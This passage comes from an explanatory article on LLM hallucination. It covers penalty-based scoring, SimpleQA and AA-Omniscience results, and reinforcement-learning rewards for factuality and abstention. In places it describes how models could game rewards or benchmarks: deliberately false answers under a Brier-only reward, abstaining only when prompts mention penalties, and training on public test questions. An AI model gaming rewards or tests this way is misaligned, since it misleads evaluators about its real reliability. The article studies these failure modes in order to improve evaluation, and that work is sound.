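| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when L is 1 or 3 and abstain when L is 9. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. With L = 3, for example, "I don't know" would earn three quarters of a point.

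Indian entrance exams use penalties like this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is the open rubric, a question that includes its own scoring rule. Stating the rule lets a model adjust how readily it abstains, so one model can be best under every penalty. When the rule is hidden, a model that abstains often wins under one penalty and one that guesses often wins under another, so nobody can say which is better. They also propose adding open rubrics to the evals that developers already compete on, because they expect little from another specialised hallucination test.

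### The SimpleQA experiment

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions with short answers, such as which years a certain Mexican general was vice president. A language model compares each response with the known answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), the ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and not attempt those it isn't confident about. But developers often report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

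Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

They tested four models from 2025 with and without this check. The prompt contained only the question under the closed rubric, and also gave the number of points for abstaining under the open rubric. The table gives the average score per question, without the check and then with it.

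| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score at L = 0 is accuracy, and the score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between them is the error rate. Under the closed rubric, the check cut wrong answers from 28% of all questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its answers differed.

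With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Accuracy rankings reflect only the drop in right answers. The check raises the model's score if the scoring deducts more than about half a point for each wrong answer.

Under the open rubric, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. At L = 0, however, Kalai and colleagues replaced the last two steps and had the model pick the better of its two answers, because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. So Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 0.71 to 0.61 and its rise from 0.71 to 0.73 come from two different procedures. This illustrates the advantage of a stated rule, because a system can only switch procedures if it can determine which one scores higher. But a developer could probably gain the same two points on an ordinary accuracy test by having the model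 pick the better of two answers.

The penalty itself also seems to matter more than telling models about it. At L = 1, all four models scored higher with the check even under the closed rubric. Stating the rule made models guess less even without the check, raising GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Higher penalties lowered the models' scores much further. With the closed rubric, the models weren't shown the penalty, so it couldn't affect their answers. The researchers therefore rescored the same answers, according to the guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. (The guide lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.) This means the scores without the check can be calculated from the table. At L = 3 they are about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.5 for Claude Opus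 4.5, −0.8 for GPT-5 and −0.9 for Grok 4. At L = 9 they range from about −1.8 to −3.7. With the check, all four are still negative at L = 9.

That alone doesn't show overconfidence, since nobody had warned the models. But without the check, all four also scored below zero under the open rubric, at both L = 3 and L = 9. A model that always abstained would have scored 0. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Either the models overestimated their chances or they did not act on the rule.

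Two features of SimpleQA make these scores worse than they would be in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* notes that the questions were selected because GPT-4 found them difficult. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. If graders marked a perfect model wrong on 3% of questions, it would score only 0.70 at L = 9. Neither feature comes close to explaining a score of −3.

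### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

In a smaller comparison in the same paper, Kalai and colleagues separated what a model knows from how readily it guesses. They ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA twice, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
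| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show the same pattern with a smaller gap. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini and wrong almost as often. The two models have about the same knowledge, but without that instruction o4-mini guesses more often when it is uncertain.

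GPT-5-mini also chose well when to abstain. When it was free to decline, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting roughly 6 right and 56 wrong. So it was right on only about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

An existing metric, the F-score, ranks GPT-5-mini first. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists it among the eval's metrics. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right, and it comes to 23% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for o4-mini. But the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing, because one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is above half the current score. A model at 23% therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than about 12% sure.

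### Is hallucination inevitable?

Whether hallucinations are avoidable depends on whether the model may decline to answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a base model that closely imitates its training text will inevitably make errors. But according to OpenAI's preprint, it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of known answers and a calculator, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, argued in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations.

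Such a system has a large δ because abstentions are far more common in its answers than in its training text, so it is badly calibrated in the theorem's narrow sense. This is not a defect in an assistant, which needs to track how likely its answers are to be right rather than reproduce the statistics of the web.

However, a database with a calculator would be of little use as an assistant. The preprint cites theoretical work in which, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some of the valid ones. "Not inevitable" therefore means that a developer can always reduce falsehoods by making the model abstain more often, not that anyone can build an error-free model as useful as today's. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that fundamental limits guarantee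 some hallucination and that scoring that rewards guesses adds to it. This seems about right for systems people would want to use.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns in text. They say no reward can teach it when to abstain, because it must always produce a next word and has no internal record of what it knows. They conclude that only an outside system can prevent hallucination, and they built one, the Licensing Oracle. It compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the claim doesn't fit. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

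Part of this objection doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who also trace hallucination back to pretraining. Their theorem applies to any model that learns a distribution of text, transformer or not. They blame scoring for the persistence of hallucination, not for its origin. And a model that has to produce a next word can still abstain, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of words.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can contain usable information about its own reliability. Ackermann and Emanuilov say it can't, and that any abstention would be one more learned pattern. But a learned pattern is good enough if it makes the model abstain on questions it would probably get wrong. GPT-5-mini's abstentions mostly fit this, since it got 43% of questions right when it chose to answer and 9% when it had to be pushed to answer. OpenAI adds that knowing one's limits can be easier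 than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that scoring can't supply missing facts, and that a model's estimate of its own reliability may be wrong on unfamiliar questions. The negative scores at L = 3 are good evidence of that weakness. Their oracle is a sensible addition where a reliable store of facts exists, but like a proof checker, it covers only what someone has written down formally.

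### Where a single penalty falls short

People who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede this and accept that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain perfectly whenever a prompt mentions penalties and go on guessing when it doesn't. GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA rose from 21% to 77% when the instructions changed, so doing well under stated rules reveals little about how a model behaves when there are none. As a partial answer, the preprint suggests putting the threshold in the system message, the standing instruction written by whoever runs the application. A hospital could demand 95% confidence there without its patients having to ask. For general chat, the model's default behaviour matters most, and a developer can measure it only with a closed rubric and a penalty of its own choosing.

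No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They propose testing each model across a range of penalties and rewarding it for adapting to them, which avoids the need to agree on one number. This doesn't help when two wrong answers to the same question differ in seriousness. Overstating the lift's capacity could kill someone, while understating it only makes people wait, but the formula deducts L for both.

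Hedged answers are also hard to score. If someone was born on 30 September, "sometime in autumn" is true and possibly useful, but it is neither the full answer nor an abstention. "I would guess 1998" is also hard to classify. If the grader marks hedged answers correct when they are right and treats them as abstentions when they are wrong, a model can hedge everything and never lose a point. The preprint calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defends it as better than a false dichotomy.

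Asking for a percentage with each answer doesn't solve this. In 2024 the models' stated confidence on SimpleQA was consistently higher than their accuracy, according to The Decoder. Even accurate percentages would not be enough, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving only false answers, if it marks each one "0% confident". When SimpleQA came out, it was also an open question whether good results on short questions carry over to long answers, which can contain many claims.

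Finally, users may prefer a model that sounds sure. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers might well find o4-mini more helpful because it nearly always gives one, and couldn't easily tell that more than three quarters of its answers are false. Naboulsi illustrates how this preference could enter training. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, chiefly because it contained more citations. Human raters who don't check sources could make the same mistake. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 came from a similar gap between what users like and what serves them. Even if every leaderboard penalized wrong answers, developers who train on such preferences would still have a reason to build models that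 guess.

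## A public ranking that penalises wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

At least one prominent leaderboard does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, two months after OpenAI's preprint attributed hallucination to accuracy scoring. It deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the preprint as a reason for this design. Only three of the 36 models tested in the paper scored above zero. By October 2026 the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a revised set of questions.

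### Questions written by an agent

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages, and people in all six already use language models.

Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's questions, whereas an agent built on GPT-5 wrote those for AA-Omniscience. The agent drafted questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded unsuitable ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the original question had many possible answers. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. Artificial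 Analysis also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

Jackson and colleagues concede that questions worded by GPT-5 may favour GPT-5 and related models. Any such advantage did little for GPT-5 at the benchmark's launch, when the model tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave so many wrong answers that its net score was about −10.

The models answer from memory, without documents or a search tool, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that searches the web. The models are told to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so it falls short of the open rubric that OpenAI's researchers proposed.

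### Four grades and two formulas

A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and chooses one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example response | Effect on net score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
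| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a source | 0 |

The grader's instructions cover hedged answers, which could otherwise earn credit for a guess. In one example, a model replies that it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grade is "not attempted", so the model gains nothing by hedging. The instructions are less consistent about numbers. One rule accepts 100.2 million for a reference answer of 100 million, but an example gives 28.1 million only partial credit for a reference answer of 28 million.

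Artificial Analysis turns the grades into a net score, which it originally called the Omniscience Index, and a hallucination rate:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows that a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), it got 57% of the questions right, more than any earlier model, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. This means that out of every 100 questions, it missed 43. It gave wrong answers to 37 of those (86%) and partial answers or none to the other 6, so its net score was 57 − 37 = 20.

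GPT-5.5 gave 94 answers that were clearly right or wrong, and 37 of them, or 39%, were wrong. The 86% figure is therefore not the share of its answers that were false. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or 0.65.

The 86% still shows that GPT-5.5 rarely declined when it didn't have the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26, which imply about 46 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave 11 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Opus 4.7.

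### From 4.8 to 54

Most of the scores below come from successive versions of Artificial Analysis' results page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*. The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Soon after launch | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
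| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| August 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| October 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Artificial Analysis changed the grader during this period. It began with a Gemini model, which had agreed with human graders better than three alternatives, and has changed graders twice since. Between the launch and March 2026, the accuracy of both Grok 4 and GPT-5 rose from 39% to 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16. The most likely reason is a more lenient grader, so differences of two or three points between months mean little.

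Version 1.1 changed the questions as well. Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 to 3,000, removing the 600 questions it had published and those that were saturated (now too easy to distinguish between models). It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Removing easy questions lowers the net score even if the model stays the same. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If the test drops 20 of the questions it got right, its net score falls to 25 (40 right minus 20 wrong, out of 80). Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes questions the model got right.

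Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, up from 43 in Artificial Analysis' September results. Corrections to faulty questions may have helped it, since a strong model loses the most when the reference answer is wrong. One model is weak evidence, but if a three-point gain is typical for the best models, most of the rise from 44 to 54 comes from a better model rather than the new questions.

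Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 without having the highest accuracy. It gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, calculated from its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong, so it would rank well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon if the leaderboard counted only right answers.

### A hallucination rate of 1%

In August and September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 1%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) explains that the model declines the vast majority of the questions. Its net score was −1, which, combined with the 1% hallucination rate, implies that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

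On the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why the model was beating far larger ones, called it almost the ideal knowledge retrieval engine, and offered to add the result to the model's description. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a rate by refusing often, which was why it had not advertised the figure.

Declining to answer was the right policy for a model with so little knowledge. Other models of about the same size mostly guessed, and had net scores between −70 and −89. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone is a mistake.

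A model can refuse often and still answer questions it should have declined. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenBMB's next small model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted only 29% of the questions. It got 8% of all the questions right and about 20% wrong, so most of the answers it gave were false. Its hallucination rate of 22% was much lower than GPT-5.5's 86%, but its net score was −12, and it would have scored 0 by declining every question.

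In March 2026 the ranking's highlights listed two Claude Opus models with a rate of 0%, but the zeros probably stood for missing results. Neither model appears in the page's underlying data, and one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a rate of 48% at the launch.

The net score makes refusal a much weaker strategy. A model that always declines gets 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch but is now far below the leaders. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

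### The overall index uses different arithmetic

Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evals. The index uses two AA-Omniscience measures in place of the net score: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and the "non-hallucination rate" (one minus the hallucination rate), with a weight of 5%.

A model that declines every question therefore gets the full 5 points for not hallucinating. Those 5 points hardly matter at the top of the index, but in December 2026 the highest-scoring open model in one class of small models had only 11 points in total.

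The formula can also fail to reward learning. Suppose a model with GPT-5.5's results, 57 right and 37 wrong, learns the answer to one of the 6 questions it had not fully answered. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.1 points to the index. But its 37 wrong answers are now out of 42 missed questions instead of 43, so its hallucination rate rises from 86% to 88%, which cancels the gain. The index rewards developers more for turning wrong answers into right ones or refusals, which is a good incentive, but a newly learned fact should still raise the score. Using the net score in the index would solve this, because the net score would rise by a full point.

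### What a one-to-one penalty assumes

A one-point penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. The ranking uses the same penalty in every field, although a threshold that may suit someone preparing for a quiz is lower than most people would want from a pharmacist.

The size of the penalty affects which model ranks first. The prompt doesn't state that size, so anyone can use the published figures to rescore the same answers with a different penalty. The share of questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly.

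| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

At half a point the two models are practically tied. At three points, Gemini 4 Carbon is far ahead.

Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might lower the penalty to half a point, because they disliked that a model could rank highly by refusing everything. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. This concern made more sense when nearly every model scored below zero. Now that the leading models score around 50, a smaller penalty would mostly reward guessing. A larger penalty would be more useful for health and law.

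As with SimpleQA, the questions are deliberately difficult, so a model that is wrong on 22% of them will probably be wrong much less often on the questions people usually ask. Jackson and colleagues warn that their classification of models as more or less reliable may not hold for other sets of questions.

### Public and private questions

If developers trained their models on the benchmark's questions, scores would rise without the models improving elsewhere. Artificial Analysis therefore published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it released them to help laboratories develop factual and reliable models. Version 1.1 drops those 600 and has a new public sample.

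A model that had memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two sets when it launched version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower.

This comparison is a weak test for memorisation, because the new public questions had only just come out and the 86 models could hardly have trained on them. It does show that the public sample is about as hard as the private one, which will make any later gap easier to interpret. A better test would take models trained after November 2025 and compare their scores on the old version's 600 published questions with their scores on the other 5,400.

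A correlation of 0.991 also leaves room for exceptions. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a model's public score will typically differ by about four points from the value predicted from its private score, so a developer that gained four points by training on the public questions would not stand out.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' online services, so those services receive the private questions, but not the reference answers. Keeping the answers private still makes memorisation much harder, and Artificial Analysis (2026) has given private test sets more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming.

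Comparing scores on public and private questions also can't detect a model that has learned to abstain only when the prompt encourages it, which is a risk with open rubrics too. AA-Omniscience uses the same prompt for every question, so the model's score would rise equally on both sets. Ruling this out would require asking the same questions without encouraging the model to abstain.

### Did the ranking change what developers do?

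Higher net scores can come from more knowledge or from fewer guesses. The data published in March 2026 let readers separate the two for successive models from the same developer. The table gives the results per 100 questions.

| Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 55 | 40 → 22 | 16 → 33 |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29 → 27 | 64 → 25 | −35 → 2 |
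| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 38 → 44 | 32 → 45 | 6 → −1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than its predecessor but gave 18 fewer wrong answers. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave 39 fewer than its own predecessor. Drops this large, with accuracy nearly constant, suggest that both developers worked on getting their models to decline to answer.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, only months after OpenAI researchers had argued against rewarding guesses. Part of the difference comes from the settings, since the table compares GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort with GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort. But at medium effort, GPT-5.2 had the same accuracy as GPT-5.1 and gave 38 wrong answers, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 then improved mainly through higher accuracy. OpenAI seems to have reduced guessing later. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 in September with accuracy no higher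 than about 65%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%.

Developers pay attention to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI gave the company access to GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites the Intelligence Index and lists AA-Omniscience among its components. The benchmark had been part of the index since January 2026, so a high hallucination rate now lowered a model's score in a ranking that developers advertise. In its reply about MiniCPM5-1B, OpenBMB said that recognising the limits of a model's knowledge was an important direction for its work.

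None of this shows that the ranking caused the change. Google and Z.ai could have been responding to OpenAI's preprint or to customer complaints. Some developers had also reduced guessing before the ranking existed. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates at the launch, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest at 26%. GPT-5.5 came out five months later with a rate of 86% and still took first place on the overall index, which is odd if the ranking was a strong influence.

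The ranking probably recorded more change than it caused, at least until the spring of 2026. A developer could provide better evidence by reporting which scores it used to train a model or to choose between candidate versions, and how a version trained without those scores performed.

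## Training a model on a factuality score

A public ranking only influences developers who care about their place in it. A developer can also use a factuality score as the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader gives each one a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. The whole process repeats over thousands of questions.

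Training a model on a factuality score makes flaws in the grader much more serious. If a bad answer scores well, it becomes more common, so the grader rewards it more often, and it becomes more common still. The model only has to produce such an answer occasionally for this to start.

### Newer models that made up more answers

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), both models hallucinated more than o1, an older reasoning model, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

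| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI doesn't state the denominator of its hallucination rate, but accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 100% on any test, so both are probably shares of all questions. If so, o1 declined 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 declined 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

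OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less. It reports only that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that finding the cause of o3's result will take more research.

The reward is a plausible cause. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, suggest that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training concentrates on mathematics and programming and neglects factuality. They found the same pattern in two other pairs of models. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, web searches supported 55% of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3 but only 45% of those made by DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The figures for Qwen 2.5 32B and the reasoning model QwQ 32B were 51% and 38%. But the models in each pair differ in more than their rewards, so these results don't establish that the reward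 is the cause.

### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

Kalai and colleagues blamed accuracy scoring for guessing, but they did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did. It compares two rewards:

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | +1 | −1 | −1 |
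| Ternary | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the binary reward is −1 for both, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. The ternary reward gives the abstention a higher score, so training makes abstaining more likely. An abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, so the model should learn to decline questions it gets right less than half the time.

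Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and also tested them on three others. The table gives averages over those three for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta.

| Training | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | With documents: right | With documents: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 56% | 34% | 58% |
| Binary reward | 35% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
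| Ternary reward | 28% | 22% | 40% | 19% |

Before training, the model declined about 15% of the questions it had to answer from memory. After training on accuracy alone, it declined almost none, and its wrong answers rose from 56% to 65%. This is good evidence that accuracy scoring can make a model guess, and better than what Kalai and colleagues had.

When the model answered from memory, the ternary reward led to 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the binary reward. With documents, there were 9 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83% to 85% with the ternary reward. An older method, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it can't answer, made the model decline 91% of the GSM8K problems.

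Stronger models had less room to improve. Llama 3.3 70B's share of wrong answers across the four sets fell from 29% to 21%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

The grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with simple rules, the trained model declined nearly all of the CRAG questions, getting about 4% wrong and almost none right. The rules probably rejected many right answers for their wording. This mistake teaches a model to stop answering when it happens in training, whereas in a filter it loses the developer some good answers.

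### How large should the penalty be?

*TIAR* (2026) points out that the ternary reward's 50% threshold stays the same however hard the questions are. A developer who wants a more cautious model could raise the penalty, but this can fail badly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Before training, about 70% of the model's answers were correct.

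With a penalty of about 2.9 points, which sets the confidence threshold at 75%, the trained model still answered 94% of new problems. With a penalty of about 9.4 points, which sets the threshold at 90%, the model declined at least 99% of them, including every problem it had previously solved in eight out of eight attempts. It should have kept answering those. During training, its accuracy on the problems it answered never rose above about 80%, so answering lost points on average. Training apparently suppressed answers to easy and hard problems alike before the model had learned to tell them apart. A larger model might learn this faster, but a developer who wants 90% confidence should probably not start training with the full penalty.

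Rewarding abstentions too generously also lowers accuracy. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for "I don't know", wrong answers on CRAG fell from 19% to 16%, but right answers fell from 57% to 51%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when a model could decline answerable questions without penalty, and recovered once the model lost points for doing so. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) assesses moderate rewards for abstaining more favorably, particularly with larger models.

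Training with a fixed penalty produces a model with a single trade-off between answering and abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore proposes training one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, which is the training counterpart of the open rubric.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the reward

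c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64.

If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately false answers with 0% confidence. The correctness term prevents this. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, while a deliberate error gets 0.

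Not every calibration score works here. The logarithmic score is also common in forecasting, and with it the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 50% this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and saying that it is wrong. The same is true of any question where its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

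Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with paragraphs of source text. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
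| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The added term barely reduced accuracy. A second experiment, with training on mathematics, gave similar results, though accuracy on other subjects was 1.6 points lower than with the correctness reward. Just asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points.

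On unfamiliar tests a gap of 21 points remains, which is too large to rely on the stated percentages as they are. The model also still answers every question, so the method reduces wrong answers only if someone withholds answers below a chosen confidence level. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that each application can choose its own level.

### Long answers: from brevity to padding

Long answers are harder to reward because they contain many claims. Graders such as VeriScore split an answer into claims, search the web for evidence and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports each claim.

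The obvious reward is the share of claims that are true. A model asked for a biography of Marie Curie could write a full answer with nine true claims and one wrong date, which would score 0.9. It could also write "Marie Curie was a scientist", which would score 1. Training on this reward therefore favours answers that are short, vague or both.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

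F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to the share of claims that are supported. The second part rewards detail. The third part rewards relevance, with R equal to 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 if not. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

The next table applies this to the two answers about Curie and to a third, which is the full answer plus ten true but irrelevant claims about the history of Warsaw. Of the three, the judge is assumed to prefer only the full, unpadded answer to the original model's answer.

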